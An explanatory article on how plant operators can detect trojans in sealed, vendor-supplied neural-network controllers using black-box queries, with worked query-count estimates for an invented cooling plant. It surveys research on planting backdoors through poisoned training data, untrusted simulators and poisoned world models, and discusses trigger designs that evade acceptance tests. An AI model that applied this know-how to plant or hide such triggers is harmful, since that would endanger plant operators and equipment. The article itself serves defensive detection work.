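# Detecting trojans in vendor-supplied controllers with only black-box query access

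## Trojans in learned controllers and what the plant operator receives

A learned controller is a trained function, usually a neural network, that turns readings from a physical plant into commands for its pumps, valves and motors. A trojan, which many papers call a "backdoor", is behaviour that somebody has planted in the controller and that stays dormant until a particular condition, the trigger, appears in the readings. The controller runs the plant well until then, but the trigger makes it issue commands the attacker chose, such as a stop at a bad moment or a motor speed many times higher than normal. Operators often buy their controllers, and the vendor may not supply the network's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) or its training data. An operator without these has to look for trojans by feeding the controller readings and examining the commands it returns.

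### The control loop

This section uses an invented cooling plant that serves a data hall as its example. Ten sensors report the chilled water's supply temperature, return temperature and flow, two temperatures and a flow for the water that carries heat to the cooling tower, the refrigerant pressure, the compressor's power draw, and the outdoor temperature and humidity. Once a second, the controller takes these readings and returns a compressor speed, a pump speed and a fan speed. This is closed-loop control, meaning that the controller's commands change the plant and therefore the readings it receives a second later.

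The controller's policy, $a = \pi(s)$, is the rule that maps the list of ten readings, $s$, to the list of three commands, $a$. Some policies also store a memory of earlier readings, so the same ten numbers can produce different commands on different days.

A tester can use such a controller in two ways. In a query, the tester gives it any ten numbers, including ones the plant would never produce, and records the output. In a rollout, the tester picks only the starting state and the disturbances, such as the weather. A simulated plant supplies the readings, and the controller's commands largely determine the next readings.

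Most industrial controllers compute a correction from the gap between a measured value and its target, or follow rules that an engineer wrote, but learned policies have started to take over some of the harder jobs. At an ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Japan, staff used to work the valves of a distillation column by hand because conventional methods could not control it. Yokogawa (2023), which supplied a replacement based on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error against a numerical reward), reported a 35-day trial, then almost a year of operation through outdoor temperature swings of about 40 °C, then formal adoption. It put steam use 40% below manual control. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the controller is still running the column and is now a routine part of operations. Yokogawa (2025) later announced a larger installation at Aramco's Fadhili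 gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several coordinated learned agents were directly controlling acid gas removal after training in a simulator that Yokogawa built. Although these figures come from the seller, and the evaluation at Fadhili was still under way at the announcement, it seems clear that learned policies directly control equipment at working plants.

Cooling has a more detailed public account. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a learned controller that ran the chillers of a university campus and of a mixed-use commercial building. Every five minutes it took 50 measurements and returned 12 settings, and it used about 9% and 13% less energy at the two sites than the rule-based controllers it alternated with. Most of its outputs were setpoints, which are targets that lower-level controllers try to reach.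 The building's management system checked each action and could alter it before it reached the equipment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) rightly describes this work as two live experiments rather than a broad rollout. The team retrained the controller every day, so a test would cover only that day's version.

Learned models also run much closer to the machinery. Some modern programmable logic controllers (the small industrial computers that run a machine or a process line) already execute pre-trained models for jobs such as load balancing and maintaining a known safe state, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote this guidance with eight partner agencies, and it lists manipulated AI models that bypass safety measures among the known risks. Yokogawa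 sells learned control for small on-site controllers with cycles as short as 0.01 seconds (Yokogawa, 2023), so the one-second cycle of the invented cooling plant is realistic.

### What the operator receives

Testers speak of white-box access when they hold the full description of a controller, weights included. Black-box access means that they can choose inputs and see outputs but cannot see weights, gradients, code or training data. (How freely they can choose those inputs, and at what cost, varies a lot from plant to plant.)

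Electricity grid operators have to simulate the wind farms, solar plants and converters that connect to their networks, including how their controllers behave. *Towards Grid Code Compliance Testing at Real-Time Speeds* (Han, Cervantes Martinez and colleagues, 2026) reports that vendors commonly supply the controllers for these simulations as encrypted or compiled files. The converter controller in its case study contained the actual field firmware, with the logic hidden and only a fixed set of inputs and outputs exposed. The researchers could still run it through a scripted series of voltage dips, frequency changes and weak-grid conditions, because these tests don't require reading the code. *Enhancing Offshore Wind Simulations* (Darii, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) treats converting manufacturers' models into shareable black boxes as a way to get detailed simulations while protecting everyone's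 intellectual property.

Even the sealed version can be hard to get. According to a report from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), models containing an inverter's real control code are not always available, may require a non-disclosure agreement, and are not provided until the buyer has selected the hardware. An operator in that position can't test the control code before choosing which inverter to buy.

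The practices above concern conventional control code. Vendors probably treat network weights the same way, though this is an inference. Weights are easier to copy than a factory's know-how, they contain much of what the vendor's training budget paid for, and the training data may come from other customers' plants. Some buyers do know more about their controller. With Yokogawa's product for small controllers, customers create the control model themselves, so they at least know what went into it. For other buyers, the measures that protect the vendor's trade secrets would also hide a trojan.

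### A controller with two modes

A trojaned controller behaves like two policies joined together. Write $T$ for the set of readings that count as the trigger, $\pi$ for the normal policy and $h$ for the harmful one. The operator has received

$$
\pi^{\dagger}(s) = \begin{cases} \pi(s) & \text{if } s \notin T \\ h(s) & \text{if } s \in T \end{cases}
$$

and cannot see the right-hand side. A clean controller is one that contains no trojan, so $\pi$ applies everywhere.

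In practice the first line holds only approximately. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *UNIDOOR*, define the attacker's aim as minimizing the average difference between $\pi^{\dagger}$ and $\pi$ over all trigger-free states. For a controller with continuous outputs, such as a pump speed, the attacker also wants the triggered output to be as close as possible to a chosen target value. A test under normal conditions therefore has to distinguish two controllers that the attacker has deliberately made alike. Nothing suggests a trojan in the ENEOS column, but a well-made trojaned controller would also have run smoothly for a year.

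Ma and colleagues distinguish trojans that force one particular action from trojans that switch the whole policy to a different goal. In the cooling plant, the first kind might set the pump speed to zero for as long as the trigger lasts. The second kind might let the water temperature rise slowly over an afternoon through commands that each look moderate. The second kind gives the attacker less precise control and needs a controller with memory, but an engineer watching the commands one at a time could easily miss it.

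The trigger itself can take several forms, and the differences matter more to a tester than the differences in effect.

The trigger can be a single sensor reading, such as 61.3 °C from the cooling plant's outdoor sensor. No weather would produce that value, so somebody would have to tamper with the sensor or its data line to set off the trojan. A tester who sweeps each sensor through its full range in fine enough steps has a decent chance of hitting a trigger like that.

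A trigger made from a combination of ordinary readings is much worse. Suppose it requires four of the ten readings to fall inside narrow bands at once, and each reading is inside its band one second in a hundred. If the four vary independently, they coincide on average once in 100 million seconds, or a little over three years. Real readings move together, so the true interval could be far longer or shorter. But no single value would look odd in a log, and the plant could reach the trigger without outside help. In networks with many sensors, an attacker may also activate the trigger across several of them at once, as *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jean and Kuniyilh, 2026) describes for power grids.

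The trigger can also be a sequence of individually ordinary readings, such as the outdoor temperature rising by a degree, falling back and rising again within ten minutes. A policy that receives only the current readings cannot respond to a sequence, so this kind of trigger only works in a controller that has memory or takes recent readings as inputs. Isolated queries won't reveal it, because the tester has to supply the whole sequence in order.

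### How researchers have shown the threat

*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first trojans in reinforcement-learning agents, using six Atari games. The trigger was a small patch in a corner of the screen, and tampering with 20,000 of 80 million training states (0.025%) was enough to implant the trojan. In Breakout, the trojaned agents averaged 621 to 741 steps before losing a life when the patch was absent, compared with 613 for a normal agent. When the patch was present, they averaged 20 to 26 steps, compared with 723 for the normal agent. An evaluator who saw only play without the patch would have had no reason to prefer one agent over another.

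*Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Younesi, Lucia and Youssef, 2026) studies a system closer to machinery than games are. It simulates a wheeled stock-taking robot whose neural controller receives the robot's position, heading and destination and returns two wheel speeds. In its hidden mode, the controller multiplies both speeds by a factor. The trigger is a square, 20 cm on a side, at the charging station. In one version the factor was nearly zero, and the robot froze about 9 cm short of the charger, which would look like an ordinary breakdown. In the other the factor was ten, and the robot lurched forward.

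The trojan was less well hidden than it could have been. The robot goes to the charger regularly, so any test that included a recharge would have set the trojan off. A trigger that also required a rare heading or destination would be harder to set off by accident. Younesi and colleagues discuss such triggers, but the two attacks they ran used the square alone. Their measurements also show some leakage outside the square, where the factor in the tenfold version deviated from its normal value by 3.4% of its range on average. If the range runs from 1 to 10, that is an average error of about 0.3 on a number that should be exactly 1. Most of this error probably arose near the edge of the square, since the plotted factor stays close to 1 until the robot gets there. For the freezing version, the same arithmetic gives an error of about 0.01, which would be very hard to tell from the normal imprecision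 of a learned controller.

Both demonstrations assume an attacker who can interfere directly with the training process or the finished software. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Fox in the Henhouse*. Their victim trains alongside a ready-made agent from a third party, which influences the victim only through legitimate moves. With 3% of the training data corrupted, the victim learned to respond to a sequence of the other agent's actions with a harmful sequence of its own. The attack's success rate peaked at over 90%, and the victim's returns fell by 80%. Plant controllers seldom train against an opponent, so these figures don't carry over to them. The attack route might, because a controller that learns alongside other agents, or inside another firm's simulator, depends on components that its developer did not write.

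### Who could plant one, and whether anyone has

The vendor could insert a trojan deliberately, and so could a single employee or a subcontractor that trains the network. Kiourti and colleagues treat the subcontractor as the stronger of two attackers; the weaker can tamper only with the training environment. In either case, the vendor may ship the trojan unknowingly, so even its sincere assurances would be worthless. Younesi and colleagues consider an intruder who alters the model after training, in the supply chain or through a software update, and needs no further access to the robot. An acceptance test at delivery cannot detect a trojan added by a later update. An attacker who also obtained the plant's operating records could choose a trigger to suit that plant, and CISA warns that collecting such data in one place helps attackers prepare a more targeted physical effect.

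There appears to be no publicly documented trojan in a learned controller at a working plant, although hidden functions have been found in conventional equipment. Younesi and colleagues' review of earlier work covers games, traffic signals, robot arms, drone landing and power-grid monitoring, and every case in it is a research demonstration. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence of safety, because few plants have used learned controllers for long, a dormant trojan produces nothing to report, and an activated one may be mistaken for a sensor fault. There is also no evidence in this record that anyone has tried to plant one. The case for testing therefore depends on what attackers could do and how much damage a plant can suffer.

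### Three tasks for the operator

"Detecting a trojan" can mean several things, and a method that is good at one may be useless for another.

An operator may want a yes-or-no verdict on whether a controller contains a trojan before putting it into service. In principle, the operator can reach this verdict without ever seeing the trojan act, for instance from subtle differences between the controller's outputs and those of controllers known to be clean. The verdict can miss a real trojan or raise a false alarm, which would mean wrongly accusing a vendor of sabotage on statistical evidence alone.

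Finding a working trigger is difficult, but it gives the operator a specific input or rollout that anyone can rerun to make the controller do something dangerous. It does not prove that anyone planted the behaviour, because clean neural networks also fail on some unusual inputs. To separate the two cases, Kiourti and colleagues require that a normally trained agent perform about the same with the trigger as without it. That criterion is sensible in a laboratory, where a clean agent is available, but the buyer of a sealed controller has no clean version to compare it with. The origin of the behaviour may not matter much when deciding whether to install the controller, since an input that reproducibly makes it stop the pumps under full load is disqualifying either way. A search that finds no trigger is much less informative, and how much less depends on the number of queries and how rare the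 trigger is.

Noticing activation in service means monitoring readings and commands while the plant runs and raising an alarm when the harmful mode takes over. The operator doesn't need to know beforehand whether the controller contains a trojan or what triggers it, but the alarm must come before the damage. The invented cooling plant makes 86,400 control decisions a day. A monitor that wrongly flags one normal decision in 100,000 would raise a false alarm on most days, and the staff would soon learn to ignore it.

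## What can be asked of a sealed controller, and what each query costs

An operator who cannot open a controller can gather evidence about it in four ways: feeding it isolated readings, running a software copy of it against a simulated plant, connecting the real device to a simulated plant, or studying logs of its normal operation. Each method can expose different triggers, and the fastest handles thousands of times more queries per day than the slowest.

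### Four kinds of test

To test with isolated readings, the tester sends the hypothetical cooling plant's controller any ten numbers and records the three commands it returns. This test doesn't show how the commands would affect the water temperature over the next hour, and it usually misses triggers that require a sequence of readings.

A rollout of a software copy shows how its commands affect the simulated plant over time, and the tester gets the full history of both. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) assumes this access for its trojan search, and also assumes that the tester can see the rewards. Power-grid engineers have a common format for such copies. *Guidelines for use of real-code in EMT models*, from CIGRE (an international association of grid engineers), describes a standard way to connect control code to power-system simulators.

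The vendor's copy may differ from the device in the plant room, and a rollout on it can't show this. The vendor might have compiled the copy from last year's version, or a dishonest vendor could have left the trojan out.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing uses the real device. A computer simulates the plant in real time, sends the device sensor readings as voltages or network messages, and reads the commands from its output terminals. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Satellite Attitude Control* (2025), the developers first ran a set of learned controllers through 10,000 simulated episodes in software. They then ported the networks to C and ran them on the satellite's own computer, while a separate processor simulated the satellite's motion. Hardware-in-the-loop testing covers the firmware that the buyer will use, but the tester still cannot see inside the device, and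 an error in the wiring or the simulated plant can look like an error in the controller. IEEE (2025) has published a recommended practice for such set-ups in electric power, including ways to assess their stability, accuracy and sensitivity.

Using existing logs requires no queries. If the cooling plant's controller issues a command every second and the logging system keeps every one, a year of operation yields about 31.5 million pairs of readings and commands. But the logs don't show what the controller would have done with other readings, and most pairs resemble their neighbours. If the trigger never occurred while the plant was running, the logs contain no trace of the harmful mode.

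### Memory and resets

A controller with memory computes $a_t = \pi(s_t, h_{t-1})$, where $h_{t-1}$ is whatever it has stored from earlier readings. The tester chooses the reading $s_t$ and sees the action $a_t$, but $h_{t-1}$ depends on every earlier query. A trigger that would work after a period of steady readings may therefore fail after a thousand random ones. The tester needs a way to reset the memory to a known state before each trial.

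Trojans differ in whether their effects outlast the trigger, as two recent attacks show. Both target controllers that rely on a world model, a neural network that predicts what will follow from each possible action. *TrojanWorld* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used a magenta sphere in the camera's view as the trigger, and trained the trojan to keep producing the attacker's action for a set interval after the sphere had gone. The trojaned systems kept at least 98.8% of their normal performance when no trigger appeared. In *When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026), the trojan's effect ended with the trigger. On a simulated arm, the match between the controller's actions and the attacker's target was 0.02 before the trigger, 0.88 during it and 0.06 afterwards, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

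A lingering effect gives the tester more chances to notice something wrong. It also makes the cause harder to find, because any earlier query may have triggered it.

Resetting a physical device usually means restarting it, which may not clear values in permanent storage. A software copy can be returned to a saved state if the vendor has built in that feature. The section on state variables in CIGRE's guidelines covers snapshots and running multiple instances of a model. Saved states matter most for search methods that try several continuations from the same moment. Chen and colleagues note that their search can start from any intermediate state, but their argument assumes that the policy depends only on the current state. With a recurrent controller, the tester would have to restore the controller's memory along with the simulated plant.

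### Limits on the output

The number at the output terminal often differs from the number the network computed. Clipping replaces any command outside an allowed range with the nearest allowed value. For example, the training procedure in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) clips every action to between −10 and 10 before the plant model receives it. If the cooling plant's network computed a command for ten times the normal pump speed, a tester who reads the output after clipping would see 100%, which is also a reasonable command on a hot day.

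Rate limits on a controller's output hide brief changes in what its policy commands. Suppose a pump is running at 60% and its speed may change by at most 2 percentage points per second. A trojan that commands a full stop for one second lowers the output only to 58%, which looks like ordinary control. The tester would have to hold the trigger for 30 seconds to see the pump reach zero. A rate limit also makes the output depend on the previous output, so even a policy without memory needs a reset between queries.

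A safety interlock is a separate mechanism that overrides the controller when a measured value crosses a limit. In the chiller experiments by Luo and colleagues, the building management system could alter each action in this way. When it does, the tester observes the interlock's behavior instead of the controller's.

The raw output gives the tester the best chance of finding a trojan, while the limited output is closer to what would reach the plant. An operator might want to measure both, but a sealed device that applies its limits internally exposes only the limited output. If an external interlock applies the limits, the operator can bypass it on a test bench, where there is no real pump to damage. Limits don't prevent all harm, since a trojan can also cause damage with permitted commands.

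### Readings that the controller rejects

Many random combinations of ten readings are physically impossible. If the chilled water flows at 50 litres a second and returns 5 °C warmer than it left, it is carrying about 1,000 kW of heat. A compressor that draws 2 kW can't remove that much in steady operation, so a controller that checks its inputs could reasonably register a sensor fault. It might then keep using the last valid reading or switch to a simple fallback rule.

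When the controller rejects a set of readings before they reach the network, it still returns three commands, so the tester may wrongly count the query as a test of the network. One warning sign is a run of very different inputs that all return the same output. Starting from logged or simulated readings and changing only a few at a time should reduce rejections, but it also keeps the tests closer to the plant's familiar operating states.

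An input check can also block a trigger while the controller is in service. The impossible outdoor temperature of 61.3 °C is harmless if the check reliably rejects it before the policy responds, but a trigger made from a combination of ordinary readings would pass the check.

### States that the simulator does not reach

A rollout can only activate a trojan if the simulated plant produces the trigger. Simulators are usually most accurate in normal operation, where their builders had data, but an attacker may prefer a trigger that occurs in a rare fault. PNNL reports several cases in which inaccurate inverter models led to wrong stability predictions. It also says that detailed modelling is needed for events like the Blue Cut Fire of August 2016 in California, during which 1,200 MW of solar generation unexpectedly dropped out.

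Some simulators end a run early by design. The procedure in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* restarts the run as soon as either of two state variables exceeds 0.2. This makes sense in training, because there is little to learn from a plant that has already failed. But a trojan test that used the same rule would never reach a trigger beyond the limit. For the cooling plant, the rule could exclude the minutes after a compressor failure, when the water is unusually warm and a wrong command would do the most damage.

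Chen and colleagues argue that their method tolerates moderate simulator errors because it uses short rollouts and only compares them with each other. This is plausible once the simulator is near the trigger. But the argument doesn't cover triggers that depend on something the simulator leaves out, such as a pressure oscillation.

### Queries per day

A device with a one-second cycle answers 86,400 queries a day. A software copy answers 864 million if we assume 10,000 a second, which is reasonable for a small network. The figures below also assume that restarting the device takes 30 seconds and that the copy can restore a saved state instantly.

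| Trials per day | Real device | Software copy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single readings, no reset | 86,400 | 864,000,000 |
| Single readings, reset before each | 2,787 | 864,000,000 |
| Ten-minute sequences, no reset | 144 | 1,440,000 |
| One-hour rollouts, no reset | 24 | 240,000 |

Sweeping each of the ten sensors through 1,000 values takes 10,000 queries. The device needs just under three hours for this, so a buyer could do it during an ordinary acceptance test. Searching through rollouts is another matter. Chen and colleagues allowed each of their searches up to 1,000 episodes. If an episode of the cooling plant lasted an hour, that would take the device 42 days and the software copy six minutes. (How many queries a rare trigger requires is a separate calculation.)

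The cycle time matters as much as the method because it limits how many queries a controller can answer. Yokogawa's small controllers, with cycles as short as 0.01 seconds, could answer up to 8.64 million queries a day. The chiller controller that Luo and colleagues ran every five minutes would answer 288 a day at its normal pace.

The software figure is too high for rollouts, because the plant model must also compute each step. If that takes a millisecond, the total is at most 86.4 million steps a day, however fast the network is. Detailed electrical simulations can be slower than the equipment they represent. An operator can make up some of the difference by running many copies at once, if the licence permits it. Running hardware tests in parallel requires buying more controllers and test benches.

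### When the vendor also supplies the simulator

The vendor often has the best model of the plant, particularly if it trained the controller on that model. Using the vendor's model saves the operator months of work, but it also lets the suspected vendor determine what the test can show. According to *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the value of a simulated evaluation depends on whether the simulator is sufficiently independent of the system it evaluates and whether it covers the relevant operating conditions. A vendor's simulator does not meet the independence condition.

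A compromised simulator could hide a trojan by never producing the trigger, or by producing it and concealing the damage. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) describes compromised world models that predict no collision where one would occur, or assign a low cost to an unsafe future. In a cooling plant, for example, the controller might stop the compressor while the simulated water stayed cold. A search for bad outcomes alone would miss this, so the tester should also examine the controller's commands.

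Researchers have mostly studied a related case, in which the buyer trains a controller with somebody else's simulator. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) planted trojans this way without seeing or changing the rewards. Their simulator occasionally adds the trigger to the state it returns. If the controller responds with the attacker's chosen action, the simulator secretly carries out a normal action instead. If the controller does anything else, the simulator executes random actions for several steps, which usually lowers the reward, so the controller learns to obey the trigger. The trojan also worked on a real wheeled robot, which accelerated into a collision.

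A tester can train shadow models, which are controllers with and without trojans, to learn how the two kinds differ. If the tester trains the supposedly clean ones in the vendor's simulator, they may acquire the same trojan as the controller under test, and the comparison would show nothing unusual. Checking the training data by eye may not prevent this. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) demonstrates attacks in which recordings that look safe lead a world model to generate dangerous training examples.

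Riaño and colleagues went further and asked whether a buyer could recognise a bad world model before using it. In their attack, the supplier controls only the model. The buyer trains a fresh controller on clean data and never sees the trigger. The model has two parts: an encoder $e$, which turns a camera image $o$ into an internal state, and a transition function $f$, which predicts the next state after an action. The attacker trains them so that, approximately,

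$$
e(T(o)) = z^{*}, \qquad f(z^{*},a^{*}) = z^{*}, \qquad f(z^{*},a) = z^{\text{trap}} \ \text{ for } a \neq a^{*}.
$$

Here $T(o)$ is the image with the trigger added, $z^{*}$ is a state the attacker selected, and $a^{*}$ is the action the attacker wants. At $z^{*}$, only $a^{*}$ keeps the predicted future safe, and every other action leads to a low-value state that is hard to leave. Through ordinary training, the buyer's controller therefore learns to choose $a^{*}$ at $z^{*}$, the state to which the trigger later sends it.

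On a simulated walking task without the trigger, a controller built on the poisoned model scored 961 and one built on a clean model scored 958. With the trigger, the controller built on the poisoned model scored 42, while one built on a clean model still scored 940, so the unusual image alone doesn't explain the drop.

The researchers then ran a buyer's usual checks, such as how well the model reconstructs images and predicts the next step, on four poisoned models and seven clean ones. Three of the poisoned models fell within the normal range on every measure, and the fourth stood out clearly. The sample is small, and the tasks used camera images of simulated robots rather than plant readings. The buyer also built the controller, which is easier to attack in this way than an independently tested one. Still, the result is a good reason not to accept a vendor's simulator just because it reproduces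 the plant's logs.

A crude independent model can help check the simulator. Suppose the chilled-water loop holds 20 tonnes of water and receives 1,000 kW of heat. With the compressor off and no other cooling, the water should warm by about 0.7 °C a minute. The tester can apply this energy balance at every step of every rollout, including rare ones that an average error would hide. This check won't catch a simulator that avoids the trigger, so the operator would still want some rollouts in a simulator from another source.

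### Matching tests to detection methods

Black-box access rules out most published defences. Chen and colleagues compare nine, including their own, and six need the model's parameters. Of the other three, Provable Defense needs clean data, and REStore comes from work on supervised learning rather than control. Only Plan2Cleanse handles triggers that consist of another agent's actions over time.

The four kinds of test support different methods, and an operator with access to several can use results from one in another. For instance, a trigger found in a software copy takes only minutes to replay on the device.

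| Kind of test | Detection methods it permits | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated readings | Sweeps and random sampling; comparison of input-output pairs with those of shadow models | Triggers that need a sequence, and harm that develops through the plant |
| Rollouts of a software copy | Guided search for single-step and sequence triggers; comparison of whole trajectories with those of shadow models | Differences between copy and device, and states outside the simulator's reach |
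| Hardware-in-the-loop | Replay of suspected triggers; short scripted sequences; comparison of the device with its software copy | Searches that need millions of queries |
| Logs of normal operation | Search for past activations; calibration of an alarm for use in service; realistic starting points for other tests | Triggers that the plant has not yet met |

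## How many queries are needed to hit a trigger

For the cooling plant, a day of queries to either the real device or a software copy is more than enough to find a trigger that depends on one or two readings, but not nearly enough to find one that needs all ten at once.

### The basic rule

Let ε be the trigger probability, meaning the chance that one query, drawn the way the tester draws them, activates the trojan. Each query then misses with probability 1 − ε. If the tester draws m queries independently, the probability that they all miss is

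$$
(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}.
$$

To push this miss probability down to a chosen value η, it is enough to take

$$
m = \frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon}.
$$

For 95% detection, η is 0.05 and the logarithm is about 3, so the tester needs about 3/ε queries. Detection at 99% takes 4.6/ε queries, and 99.9% takes 6.9/ε. Going from 95% to 99.9% therefore takes only about 2.3 times as many queries, while a trigger that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many at any given confidence level.

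*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026, preprint) gives an example in which each query has a probability ε = 0.001 of hitting the trigger. The first hit then takes 1,000 queries on average. The paper gives 2,996 queries for a 95% chance of detection and 4,606 for 99%. Its theorem says a tester requires this many, but the proof shows only that they are enough. The difference is negligible in practice, since the true minimum for 95% is 2,995.

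By the same rule, a tester who gets no hit in m independent queries can rule out, at 95% confidence, any trigger with a probability above 3/m. A day of testing on the device, with 86,400 queries, can rule out triggers more common than about 1 in 29,000, but would almost certainly miss a trigger with a probability of 1 in 64 million.

These query counts are for activating the trigger, which only helps if the tester notices. If the tester recognises only one activation in ten, ε is effectively ten times smaller and the test needs ten times as many queries. Srivastava gives a similar result for triggered and normal outputs that overlap statistically. If the two output distributions differ by at most c, on a scale from 0 to 1, then cε replaces ε in the comparison of a single query's results.

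### Query counts for the cooling plant

Suppose the tester draws each of the ten readings uniformly over its range and independently. The trigger fires when k particular readings each fall in a window covering 5% of their range, regardless of the other readings. A query then hits the trigger with probability ε = 0.05^k, so each additional reading in the trigger multiplies the expected number of queries by 20.

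| Readings in the trigger (k) | One query in … hits | Queries for 95% detection | Real device | Software copy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20 | 60 | 1 minute | under 0.01 seconds |
| 2 | 400 | 1,200 | 20 minutes | 0.1 seconds |
| 3 | 8,000 | 24,000 | 6.7 hours | 2.4 seconds |
| 4 | 160,000 | 480,000 | 5.5 days | 48 seconds |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 9.6 million | 111 days | 16 minutes |
| 6 | 64 million | 190 million | 6 years | 5.3 hours |
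| 7 | 1.28 billion | 3.8 billion | 120 years | 4.4 days |
| 10 | 10 trillion | 31 trillion | 970,000 years | 97 years |

The 6.7-hour estimate for hitting the three-reading trigger assumes that the copy answers 10,000 queries a second and that the policy has no memory. If the device needs a 30-second restart before each query, hitting the trigger takes almost nine days. At one query every five minutes, the pace of the chiller controller that Luo and colleagues ran, it would take 83 days.

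The tester doesn't need to know which readings the trigger uses, because each random query sets every reading at once. The total number of sensors doesn't matter either, so a three-reading trigger is as easy to hit in a plant with 50 sensors as in one with ten.

The number of queries needed depends heavily on window width, which the attacker chooses. With windows 1% wide, the three-reading trigger has a probability of one in a million, and testing the device takes 35 days. A very narrow window also means the plant will reach the trigger less often by itself, which is a drawback for an attacker who relies on that but not for one who can tamper with the sensor data.

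### Designed tests

Random draws waste some effort, because two queries can land in the same region. How much could a tester save by spacing them well?

If the controller behaves perfectly normally outside the trigger, choosing queries systematically instead of at random reduces the number needed for 95% detection by at most a factor of about three. Dividing the range of each of the k readings into 20 equal windows gives 20^k boxes that don't overlap. Any of them could be the trigger, and each query lands in only one. A test that is certain to hit the trigger therefore needs at least 20^k queries, which is 1/ε, where ε is the fraction of the input space that one box covers. If all the boxes are equally likely to be the trigger, 95% detection needs at least 0.95/ε queries, compared with about 3/ε for random draws.

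A tester can get fairly close to this floor. For three-reading triggers, the tester gives each sensor 23 evenly spaced values, numbered from 0 to 22. Each query comes from a polynomial of degree two or less with coefficients from 0 to 22, evaluated modulo 23 at ten fixed, distinct points to give the ten readings. Any three values determine such a polynomial, so using every polynomial once produces each combination of values on any three sensors exactly once. Because the values are less than 5% of the range apart, every window contains at least one. The resulting 23³ = 12,167 queries are half as many as random testing needs, and they are certain to include the trigger. For six readings, the same construction takes 148 million queries instead of 190 million, a saving that hardly justifies the extra work.

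The reduction in tests is much larger in software and chip testing. NIST's *Semiconductor Design Verification Technical Plan*, from the US standards agency, gives the example of 1,000 on/off variables, where 71 designed tests cover all 1,329,336,000 three-way combinations of settings. Random tests would do nearly as well, because each combination has a one in eight chance of appearing in any given test, and 180 random tests cover them all with 95% probability. The test set is small because each variable has only two settings, and a cooling plant whose trigger depends on narrow windows doesn't have this advantage.

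Unlike random draws, a fixed list of tests also lets an attacker who knows the list put the trigger in a gap between tests, for instance by using windows narrower than the spacing above. Mathematicians call the volume of the largest empty box among a set of points its dispersion. *Lower bounds on the minimal dispersion of point sets via cover-free families* (Trödler, Volec and Vybíral, 2025) reviews how many points it takes to leave no empty box larger than ε in the space of d readings, and adds new lower bounds. A constant times d² log(d)/ε points is always enough, and for extremely small ε, at least d/(2.72ε) are necessary. For ten readings, that minimum is 3.7/ε. Uniformly random points can also leave no large gaps on average, and Hinrichs, Krieg and colleagues (2019), in *Expected dispersion of uniformly distributed points*, show that the number needed grows linearly with d.

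The tester can avoid needing these extra queries by drawing the queries at random after the vendor has delivered the controller. The attacker then has to choose a trigger without knowing the queries, and 3/ε queries are enough for a 95% chance of detecting any trigger the attacker chooses.

### Readings that move together

Real readings aren't independent. In the cooling plant, the water from the cooling tower gets warmer when the weather does. A trigger that needs both temperatures to be in the top 5% of their logged values would match one logged moment in 400 if they were independent, but one in 20 if they always rise and fall together. A trigger that needs hot weather and unusually cold tower water might not occur in the logs at all.

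So ε depends on both the trigger and how the tester draws queries. Drawing queries from logs works well for triggers that the plant could reach by itself, while drawing them uniformly works better for unusual combinations of inputs that an attacker would have to create. A tester who can't guess which kind of trigger to expect can draw half the queries each way, and will need at most twice as many as with the better method alone.

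Input checks can greatly increase the number of uniform queries needed to hit a trigger. If the controller rejects 99 of every 100 random combinations as physically impossible, and rejects combinations containing the trigger at the same rate, only one query in 100 reaches the network. The three-reading trigger then takes 2.4 million queries, or 28 days on the device.

Readings are also related over time, which breaks the independence between queries. A rollout of the cooling plant yields 3,600 readings an hour, but most of them nearly repeat the one before. Say the plant spends a fraction ε of its time in the trigger condition, and each visit lasts D seconds on average. Visits then begin about ε/D times per second, and if they come at irregular intervals, a tester needs roughly

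$$
m = \frac{D\,\ln(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon}
$$

seconds of operation to see one with probability 1 − η. For ε of 1 in 8,000 and ten-minute visits, that comes to 166 days of plant time instead of 6.7 hours. A fast software copy would still get through it in 24 minutes, if the plant model can keep up. Starting many short rollouts from different states reduces the repetition.

### Triggers that need a sequence

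A sequence trigger can be treated as an ordinary trigger in a larger space. If the controller stores the last L sets of ten readings, its input is effectively a list of 10L numbers, and the basic rule still holds with ε measured over such lists. Similarly, for triggers made up of another agent's actions, Chen and colleagues count the trigger's activation as part of the state, so that formally the trojaned policy still depends only on the current state.

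Rare triggers are much harder to hit in this larger space. A trigger that needs two readings in 5% windows at each of three successive steps is as rare as one that needs six readings in 5% windows at a single step. Hitting it takes about 190 million queries, even if the tester never has to reset the controller.

Smooth sequences are harder to hit with random inputs. Suppose a trigger follows one particular ten-minute course of the outdoor temperature, with a tolerance of 5% of the range. If the tester draws a new random temperature every second, all 600 values must fall within the tolerance, and the probability of that is about 1 in 10^781. No query budget is large enough, so the tester has to generate sequences that resemble real weather.

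Suppose instead that the simulated temperature rises by a degree, falls by a degree or stays put each minute, with equal probability. There are 59,049 such courses over ten minutes. If only one activates the trojan, 95% detection takes 177,000 sequences, which is 3.4 years on the device and three hours on the copy. If the trojan accepts any course with a rise, a later fall and another later rise, 70% of the courses qualify, and three tries are enough. A sequence trigger can thus be almost impossible or very easy to hit, depending on how exactly the attacker specified it. (The loose version would also go off by accident all the time, so a careful attacker wouldn't use it.)

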